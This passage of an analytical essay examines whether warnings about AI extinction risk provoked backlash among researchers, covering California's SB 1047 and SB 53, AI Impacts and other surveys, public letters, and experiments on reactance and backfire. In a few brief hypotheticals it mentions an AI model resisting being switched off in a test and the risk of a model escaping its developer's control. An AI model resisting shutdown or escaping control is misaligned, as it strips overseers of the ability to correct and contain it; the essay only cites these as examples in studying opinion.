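| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, 30% for later violations, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

For open weights, the most important change from SB 1047 was that SB 53 does not require courts to decide whether a release was reasonable. A company that publishes dangerous weights may still be sued under older law, but it can comply with SB 53 by disclosing its safety practices honestly and following them. Both bills protected whistleblowers and proposed CalCompute.

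Wiener's message changed as well. According to a press release from the California State Senate, SB 53 wrote companies' voluntary commitments into law so that the companies would compete on equal terms. Supporters of SB 1047 had made the same point, but alongside warnings of catastrophe. Wiener could now cite a report co-led by Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047. When Newsom signed SB 53, Li and her two co-leaders said it moved California towards the principles in their report.

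Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed it. Academics do not seem to have campaigned against it on the scale of 2024. Some researchers who had opposed SB 1047 supported a different proposal that year, a voluntary testing scheme, according to the California State Senate's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*. Professors who wanted to use Meta's next model had much less to fear from SB 53's new disclosure requirements than from SB 1047.

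By the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, opponents of state regulation had turned to the federal government and to elections. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and Andreessen Horowitz was a major backer of the political funding network Leading the Future. The most visible opposition in 2026 therefore came from investors and companies rather than university researchers.

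### How much industry money explains

Companies and investors had an obvious interest in defeating SB 1047. Fortune (2024) lists Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and much of Big Tech among the bill's critics. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* came from the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had launched and that included Berkeley and other universities. Only nine of the 228 signatories of the veto letter gave their title as professor, and most of the rest were founders, executives, investors or engineers. Two of the first three professors listed, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, had co-founded the data and AI company Databricks.

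Li had a financial interest too. Lovely points out in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited her op-ed mentioned her billion-dollar start-up, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Readers should have been told about this, though it doesn't make her argument about open weights wrong.

The bill's supporters also had financial backing. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, funded the Center for AI Safety. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism as "EA just doing EA things". One signatory of the veto letter claimed supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had co-founded a company that tests AI models, and gave up his stake during the dispute.

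Money probably explains how widely the academic objections spread better than it explains why academics held them. Few of the graduate students who signed the University of California statement can have had much to gain from Meta's profits, but many needed open models for their work. Lobbyists and politicians then spread the objections much further than the academics could have alone. NetChoice quoted research, CalChamber quoted the statement, and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she opposed the bill. After the veto, Ng thanked Li, LeCun, Tan and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, for helping to defeat the bill.

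The companies were also divided over the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously favoured it after the amendments. Elon Musk supported it although he owned an AI company it could have covered.

### Backlash or ordinary opposition

Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes Wiener: "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." Encode Justice's Sunny Gandhi also told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a large counter-offensive. Their surprise suggests they considered the bill a modest safety measure, while opponents saw it as part of a longer dispute. One signatory of the veto letter asked Newsom to ignore "these doomsayers who have no evidence", and another complained of "fear mongering". Earlier warnings about AI risk seem to have made the bill less acceptable to these signatories.

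Most of the objections were ones people raise against any costly rule. Car makers and banks complain about liability and vague standards too, and warnings about extinction play no part in their complaints. Many of the opponents also had older commitments. Aaron Gokaslan, a doctoral student at Cornell who signed both Mozilla's statement and the veto letter, told Newsom that he had helped create the open-source language model community five years earlier, so he had reason to defend open models long before the Center for AI Safety sponsored a bill that might restrict them.

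The response to SB 53 also suggests that academics objected more to the burden of SB 1047's rules than to the fear behind them. Wiener wrote both bills, two of the three sponsors of SB 1047 returned, and SB 53 still covers the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. If academics had mainly objected to SB 1047 because it was motivated by existential risk, many should have opposed SB 53 as well. But Wiener changed the substance, the process and the message at once, so Li's involvement or the calmer language may account for some of the difference.

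Outreach still contributed indirectly to the opposition, because SB 1047 would probably not have existed without years of warnings about catastrophic AI. The campaign against the bill was therefore a reaction to the political success of outreach. It is much weaker evidence that the warnings made researchers less willing to believe in the danger.

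## What surveys show about polarization among researchers

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and by the end of 2024 their survey answers had moved slightly towards concern. The published figures don't show researchers splitting into two increasingly opposed groups, but they might not reveal such a split, because most are medians and each survey used a new sample.

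### Four signs of polarization

Polarization could appear in survey data in four ways. Researchers' estimates of the risk could spread out, though this would not require separate camps, since answers could range evenly from 0% to 60%. The estimates could cluster around two values, with few in between. Researchers' views on different questions could become more closely correlated, so that anyone who knew a researcher's view of extinction risk could guess their views on regulation and open weights. Or researchers on each side could come to dislike the other side more.

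Journalists usually quote the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, which can stay the same even when a group splits in two. Suppose nine researchers all put the risk between 4% and 6%, with a median and a mean of 5%. A year later, four of them say 0%, one says 5% and four say 50%. The median is still 5%. The mean has risen to about 23%, but it would also be 23% if all nine had given that answer. The quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, would distinguish the two cases, because they would be 0% and 50% after the split but both 23% if everyone agreed.

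A backlash that made sceptics more certain could leave even the mean estimate almost unchanged. If one researcher in a group of 100 lowers their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold drop, the group's mean falls by only about 0.01 percentage points. If another raises theirs from 10% to 50%, the mean rises by 0.4 points.

### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It emails people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two venues, and those since 2023 have covered six. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The questions have changed little, and the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones.

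The main question since 2022 has been how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives answers to that question, except for 2016, when AI Impacts asked only how likely the long-run effects of human-level AI were to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Outcome | Median | Mean | Lower and upper quartiles |
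|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | "Extremely bad" effects | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | – | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | – |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% | 1% and 25% |

The respondents column counts everyone in the survey, but AI Impacts gave people different versions of some questions. In 2023, for example, 1,321 people answered the version in the table, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024 and received 2,052 replies. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

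The 2022 survey ended in early August, before the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey took place in October, after the pause letter, the TIME op-ed and the statement on extinction. The median was 5% both times, so the middle of the field did not shift sharply during what was then the most intense public argument about AI risk. But as the nine researchers show, a field can split while its median stays the same.

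People often quote these figures as the chance that AI kills everyone. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view among researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the survey question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their power. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and severe disempowerment at 9% would answer 10%, and Scher's version would overstate their estimate of extinction risk tenfold.

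### Why the median doubled

Between 2023 and 2024, the median doubled but the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. This is probably because people guess probabilities in round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%, so the median tends to stay at one popular number and then jump to the next.

Suppose 52 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less, the other 48 answer 10% or more, and the median is 5%. If four people change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median rises to 10%, even though the other 96 answers stay the same and the mean rises by only 0.2 points.

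Something similar seems to have happened among the real respondents. According to Portfolio, 51% of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave a figure of at least 10%, across all three versions of the question. For 2023, IFLScience puts that share at 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version. About half of the respondents that year answered the general version and about a quarter answered each of the other two. Only one version had a median of 10%, so fewer than half of the respondents to each of the others can have given 10% or more. These figures put the combined share for 2023 between about 44% and 48%, so a net shift of three to seven percentage points was enough to double the median.

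If all of those people had moved from 5% to 10%, the mean would have risen by at most 0.35 points. The rest of the increase must have come from researchers who gave much higher answers than their counterparts in 2023, although chance may account for part of it. It is fair to say that concern rose modestly, but not that researchers' fear of extinction doubled.

### A wide spread, but not obviously two camps

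Answers in 2024 varied widely. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and Portfolio reports that 26% put it at 25% or more. The combined mean was 18.2%, so some in the most worried group must have given very high figures. If the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 13%, the remaining 26% would have averaged about 52%.

Answers near 50% may exaggerate how many researchers are worried, because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Low answers may hide how dismissive some researchers are. Few people are used to distinguishing 1% from 0.001%, so someone who considers the whole idea absurd may still write 1%.

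It is harder to tell whether the spread grew. The 2023 mean was also far above the median, so some researchers were already very worried. The gap between the two shrank from 11.2 points to 8.3, but this is poor evidence of convergence because the median jumped to the next round number. The missing 2023 quartiles would help, since a fall in the lower quartile and a rise in the upper one would clearly indicate divergence. AI Impacts has published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code, which should make such comparisons easier.

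Low uncertainty about the average forecast can also be mistaken for agreement among researchers. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues plot the average forecast with an uncertainty band that is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. They warn that the band narrowed because more people answered, and that individual forecasts had not converged.

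Many researchers combine beliefs associated with opposite sides of the public debate, which would presumably be less common if the field were split into two hostile camps. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents were optimists who took something like extinction seriously. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

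The 2024 answers don't cluster tightly either. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more research on AI safety, while 49% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 10%. At least 21% of researchers must therefore have wanted more safety research despite giving a fairly low risk. But "AI safety" can include much that has nothing to do with extinction, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' definition.

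Researchers were most evenly divided about speed. When AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. This looks more like a flat distribution than two peaks, because nearly as many people chose the current pace as chose either alternative. But the share who wanted a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. A smaller survey of 111 experts found two clusters of beliefs, but it used a different sample and different questions.

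### Dietterich's refusal

Some researchers objected to the surveys themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

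His point about the assumption is fair for the questions that include it. Someone who sees a 20% chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, would answer 10% to a question that assumes the machine exists and 2% to one that doesn't. The question about extinction or disempowerment in the table makes no such assumption, but Dietterich's broader complaint applies to it too. Although he liked some of the questions, he doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and he wanted funders to pay for research that did.

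Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions emphasised extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that people were using such vague ideas to obscure more urgent problems. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that promote effective altruism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the effective altruism movement's campaigns about AI, told Scientific American that the movement's reputation was deteriorating and that "backlash is coming". Katja Grace replied that it was important to know whether most researchers were concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask. She also said that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction.

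AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's wording in more detail. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. Half of the respondents rated everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. These checks make it unlikely that one clumsy phrase produced the result. They don't address van Erven's complaint, because none of the versions specifies how AI would cause the catastrophe, and a researcher who had to describe the steps might give a different number.

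Wording affects researchers' other forecasts. In the 2024 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042 but every occupation only by 2098, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The difference between medians of 5% and 10% is small compared with that 56-year gap. AI Impacts accepts that the answers are rough estimates but argues that they are still useful because many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried.

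### People who don't answer

Even a well-worded survey can give misleading results if the people who answer it are unrepresentative. AI Impacts tries to limit this problem by paying respondents, sending many reminders, and describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

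AI Impacts acknowledges that worried researchers may have been more willing to take part, but the median was not the result of large numbers of campaigners answering the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people, and the median was still 5% among those who had thought about the subject little or very little.

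Refusals like Dietterich's could matter more. A poll that AI Impacts calls tiny and informal suggested that something like 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts considers this figure unlikely. In 2023, 85 of every 100 people invited did not answer, so the figure implies eight or nine such refusals per 100 invitations. If all of these people would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be the response about 45% of the way up the actual responses, ranked from lowest to highest, which was still 5%.

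The same assumption has a larger effect on the 2024 results. Since 49% of respondents were already below 10%, adding nine answers of zero for every 100 people invited would bring the median back under 10%. The apparent doubling could therefore disappear if a plausible number of refusals were counted as zeros.

If researchers irritated by talk of extinction decline the survey, the field would also look less polarized than it is, because the results would leave out people at one end of the distribution. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. If that irritation explains part of the fall, a growing backlash could even make researchers look more worried, because the angriest would stop answering. But AI Impacts also invited more people, and surveys sent to more people usually get lower response rates. It cites an analysis by Hamilton that implies a rate of around 10% for a survey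 sent to more than 20,000 people.

The sample also includes few people from two groups that argue loudly about extinction. Margaret Mitchell complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts did not include the leading AI ethics conferences. She was invited to take the survey but ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. At the other end of the debate, Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. The published results therefore mainly describe the large population between these groups, which may be calmer than either.

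### Other surveys of researchers

The most comparable question in other surveys is how much priority AI safety research should have. In 2016, 49% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted it to have higher priority. Zhang and colleagues found 68% in 2019, and AI Impacts found 72% in its 2024 survey. This share should have fallen if many researchers had turned against the whole subject, including work on reliability.

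In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and found that 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. We can't convert this figure into a median probability because one researcher might call a 2% risk plausible while another might use the word only above 20%.

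The AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% were academics and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reports that more than three quarters thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This contradicts the confident timelines of some company leaders, but respondents who hold this view may still share those leaders' fears if they expect a dangerous system to come from a new method.

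AI researchers appear less concerned about existential risk when surveys ask about their priorities than when surveys ask about probabilities. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still worry more about the disinformation they see every day. Among AI Impacts' 2024 respondents, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

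Tech Brew (2025) also reports that researchers are divided over how fast to build AI. Four in ten said developers should not build it as quickly as possible, and 29% said they should. About three in ten were in neither group, a division similar to the one AI Impacts found.

Surveys of risk specialists reveal little about how ordinary machine learning researchers reacted to warnings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is useful for ranking dangers, but 269 of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked at leading AI companies.

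### A majority for slowing down?

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey, apparently by the online publication Cybernews, wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% of the respondents wanted to slow development, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace.

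Cybernews questioned only 103 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error on a figure of 55% would be about ten percentage points, so the true share could have been below half. They were also more loosely defined as a group than AI Impacts' respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes them as people who had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed.

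The 55% is not directly comparable with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Cybernews asked about the most powerful models, while AI Impacts asked what pace of global progress would make people most optimistic. Cybernews also ran its survey from 1 to 9 October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when the danger was constantly in the news. Support for slowing down may still have risen sharply, since AI systems improved greatly between the two surveys.

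Its respondents did not form two obvious camps either. Asked how plausible it was that an AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% said very plausible, 33.3% somewhat and 7.8% not at all. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but more than 40% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more.

How people come to answer a survey can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The audience included non-researchers and answered more than two years later, but many had presumably come because the subject already worried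 them.

### Counting signatures

Public letters are a second, more biased measure of opinion. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, employees of leading AI companies warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately control the pace of that research. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* later reported more than 1,250.

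ACS described the signatories as AI researchers who had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". This overstates the request, since someone can want the ability to slow down without wanting to use it yet. The statement doesn't mention extinction, and its signatories are employees of AI companies, who may not all be researchers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

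A count of signatures also doesn't show what share of the people asked chose to sign. If the organisers reached 5,000 eligible employees, 1,171 signatures would represent 23% of them, but if they reached 20,000, it would be 6%. Employees who disagreed had no way to register a "no", and some who agreed may have stayed silent to protect their jobs. Others may have signed because their managers had. These biases are hard to estimate and don't all push in the same direction.

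Mozilla's 2023 statement in favour of openness had more signatures than the staff statement, but this doesn't mean that more researchers oppose slowing down. Someone could consistently sign both if they support open models today and want governments to be able to slow automated AI research later. Letters make positions look more opposed than they are because signatories can't endorse only part of the text.

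The July statement has one advantage over the surveys, because it records a public commitment by named employees of the companies whose researchers AI Impacts probably underrepresents. Together with the survey results, it makes it hard to argue that only outsiders are worried.

### What nobody has measured

For each survey, AI Impacts invites people who have recently published, so newcomers to the field enter the sample and people who have stopped publishing drop out. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who all put the risk at 5%. Over the next year they lower their estimates to 2%, and 100 newcomers arrive who put it at 15%. The mean rises from 5% to 8.5%, even though every original researcher has become less worried. The real surveys could hide a backlash among established researchers in the same way. They could also hide growing concern among established researchers, if newcomers are more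 sceptical and offset it in the average.

Only repeated surveys of the same people could show this. Some researchers must have taken part in more than one AI Impacts survey, and matching their answers would be an easy start, though those willing to answer twice may be unusually patient with the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the closest thing to a suitable panel. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for predictions about AI and tracks their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026 it asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. But its experts are not a sample of machine learning authors, and forecasts alone can't show what people think of those who disagree with them.

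No survey of AI researchers appears to have measured how much the two sides dislike each other. Political scientists often ask people to rate an opposing party on a scale from cold to warm, and a survey could similarly ask AI researchers to rate "people who warn that AI may cause extinction" and "people who dismiss such warnings." More practical questions might work better, such as whether a researcher would take on a doctoral student from the other side or trust its members to review a paper fairly. Roytburg and Miller's map of who writes papers with whom is the closest existing substitute, but it is at best a very indirect measure of dislike.

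## Reactance, backfire and identity: what the psychology supports

Surveys such as AI Impacts' record how worried researchers are, but they can't show how warnings affect them. Psychologists have studied the effects of warnings and other persuasive messages in experiments, mostly about health and politics. The experiments suggest that people often resent pressure, that they very rarely move away from a message's conclusion, and that members of opposed groups can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Almost all the participants were students or members of the public, so applying the results to AI researchers means arguing by analogy. One exception is Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which included a small experiment.

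### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. Reactance is the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom to choose. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) explains that people believe they are free to do, feel and think certain things, and want to restore any freedom that someone threatens. The urge is stronger the more they value that freedom. They may do the opposite of what a message asks, or restore their freedom indirectly by criticizing the source, denying the danger or coming to like the choice they were warned against more.

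*Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) reports a classic experiment in which Duke University students were ordered to argue for something they already believed. The students first rated several statements, including one about federal aid to church-run schools, on 31-point scales. The experimenters then told them that they would write an essay on that subject and that a partner in another room would choose the side both of them took. Each student received a forged note that picked the side she already favoured. In the control group, the supposed partner wrote that she would prefer this side "if it's all right with you". In the other groups, she wrote that she had decided for both of them. Some of these students expected only one such order, and others expected five.

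Students in the control group moved 1.4 points further towards their original view. Those who expected a single order moved 0.3 points away from it, which was not reliably different from the control group's change. Those who expected five orders moved 4.2 points away. Because every note supported the student's own opinion, disagreement with the partner can't explain the change. Dislike doesn't explain it well either, since the three groups rated their partners similarly on likability and competence.

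Other researchers have had mixed success in producing such reversals. Eyres (1974) used the same design, but his main analysis did not support the original finding. Bessarabova (2010) found that a strong threat to freedom moved people's attitudes and intentions in the wrong direction. Sensenig and Brehm thought reactance would more often weaken a message than reverse its effect.

For many years researchers inferred reactance whenever a message failed, which Reynolds-Tylus considers a mistake. They now usually measure it as a combination of anger and negative thoughts, an approach supported by Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants. Some researchers also ask participants whether the message "tried to make a decision for me", because an insult or a weak argument can annoy people without threatening their freedom.

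Rains also found that controlling phrases such as "you must" increased reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports the same effect, with a modest correlation of 0.20 between forceful language and reactance. If half of a group read a forceful message and half a gentle one, roughly 58% of the first half would feel more reactance than the median reader, compared with 42% of the second. Angrier people were also less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23), though some may have become angry because they already disagreed. Messages about what people would lose provoked no more reactance than messages about what they would gain. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined results from 10,658 people and found broadly what the theory predicts, but with considerable variation between studies.

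The theory predicts that AI researchers will resent requests more than forecasts. The claim that advanced AI might cause extinction is frightening, but it doesn't by itself tell the listener what to do. "You must stop your research" threatens a researcher's freedom to choose what to work on, which academics value highly, and a ban on publishing threatens another freedom. This fits Hobbhahn's experience that people responded better when he explained the worry than when he tried to convert them.

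Advocates could try reminding researchers that the choice is theirs. Reynolds-Tylus describes an experiment in which students felt less threatened by a message about exercise if it ended by saying they were free to decide. A similar line in radio advertisements for organ donation made no difference. Some advocates couldn't sincerely add such a line, because they think a laboratory's work may kill everyone and don't regard it as a matter of personal choice. A softer message might also hide what they want.

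### Backfire

Reactance does not always lead to backfire, in which a person's belief moves away from the message's conclusion. The best-known evidence of backfire comes from five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with American undergraduates in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a doubtful claim, and some of the articles included a correction.

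*Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the most famous of these experiments. Participants read an article that quoted President Bush implying that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some also read a correction, which cited an official report that Iraq had neither stockpiles nor an active weapons programme. Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who did not.

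Corrections backfired in only two of the five experiments. *Processing political misinformation* reports that the Iraq result did not recur in 2006, when the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives by then, which may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the results. *Processing political misinformation* also reports two further experiments, neither of which produced a backfire of this kind.

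When other researchers tested corrections on dozens of issues, they found almost no backfire. Nyhan now agrees that such effects are "extremely rare in practice". He and Reifler later worked with the same researchers on an experiment about Donald Trump's claims on crime. A correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

Some climate researchers have still reported backfire. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites a study in which Republicans became less supportive of climate policies after learning how climate change might affect health. In another study, information about the scientific consensus backfired among strong supporters of free markets. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* discusses more mundane explanations for such results. Many of the studies relied on a single question, and Swire-Thompson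 and colleagues found that unreliable questions can produce apparent backfire. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

Nyhan argues instead that corrections usually work to some extent, but false beliefs last because the effect fades while people keep hearing the false claim from politicians and media they trust. For example, in April 2011 President Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the rumour that he was born abroad. More Americans then believed he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level.

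The same could happen to a machine learning researcher who leaves a talk somewhat more worried about AI. If colleagues spend the next six months joking about doomers, the worry may fade. An advocate who meets the researcher a year later and finds them dismissive might conclude that the talk backfired, even though it had made the researcher more worried for a while.

People can also accept a fact without changing the opinion it was supposed to support. Nyhan cites studies in which people updated their factual beliefs but assigned blame in a way that suited their politics. Similarly, a researcher may accept that an AI system resisted being switched off in a test, but decide that the test was contrived and be no more afraid of extinction than before.

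A message can also be unpopular without backfiring. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. This may matter for planning a public campaign, but it doesn't mean the extinction messages made anyone less worried. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made members of the public more inclined to think AI could cause it.

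Most backfire experiments test corrections of claims known to be false, such as the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the US invaded in 2003, whereas nobody yet knows whether AI will cause extinction. They also usually test only one or two messages, while some AI researchers have argued about extinction for over a decade. The experiments therefore can't rule out backfire among those researchers, but they give little reason to expect it.

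### Identity-protective cognition

In identity-protective cognition, people judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them against their own group. It is a form of directionally motivated reasoning, in which people process information to reach a conclusion they want. According to *Tea Party Health Narratives and Belief Polarization*, people reasoning this way look for information that supports their views, argue against information that doesn't, and find the supporting information more convincing.

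Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues found that Americans with opposed cultural values were more divided about the risks of climate change if they were good with numbers and knew more science. They argued that skill at reasoning can widen this division. On their account, someone who disagrees with their friends about climate change has little influence on the climate but may lose the friends, and people who reason well are better at finding reasons to keep agreeing with their friends.

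In a later experiment, Kahan and his colleagues gave people a table that was easy to misread. Suppose 200 of 300 patients who use a skin cream get better, as do 80 of 100 who don't use it. The cream seems to work if one compares 200 with 80, but only 67% of its users improved, while 80% of the others did. Numerate people were better at interpreting a table like this. When the same numbers supposedly showed whether a ban on concealed handguns reduced crime, numerate people did much better if the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed more than less numerate ones did.

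Several later studies by other researchers, including one with a large representative sample of Americans, did not find that numerate people were more politically biased than others. The idea that people protect their group's beliefs may still be right, but the claim that numeracy increases this bias looks doubtful.

In 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change could also come from people who want to be accurate but start with different beliefs or trust different sources. The same could happen with AI.

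Evidence of AI risk can widen the disagreement between two researchers, and make one of them less worried, even if both follow the rules of probability and neither is protecting a group. Suppose an AI company reports that one of its models tried to avoid being switched off. One researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and trusts the company. She thinks such a report is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so her estimate should rise to about 31%. Another starts at 1% and suspects the company publishes frightening results to attract investors. He thinks the report is half as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, perhaps because a company that saw a real danger would keep quiet, so his estimate should fall to about 0.5%. The gap between them grows from 9 percentage points to about 30.

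We also can't clearly predict AI researchers' reactions from identity-protective cognition without knowing which group they want to please. A professor whose colleagues find talk of extinction embarrassing has a reason to dismiss it. At Anthropic, where Samuel Marks says senior employees tend to be more concerned, an ambitious junior employee may have a reason to take it seriously. The theory can explain both reactions after the fact, so it is hard to test with anecdotes.

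### Field's experiment on AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested warnings on people who work in AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Around 9% worked on AI safety, mostly people from a research fellowship that Field had attended.

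Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. Each respondent then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem;
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that focuses on other technologies;
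- a vivid scenario about the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the baseline.

Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. But 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have thought the risks were overstated and that researchers should still be concerned about them.

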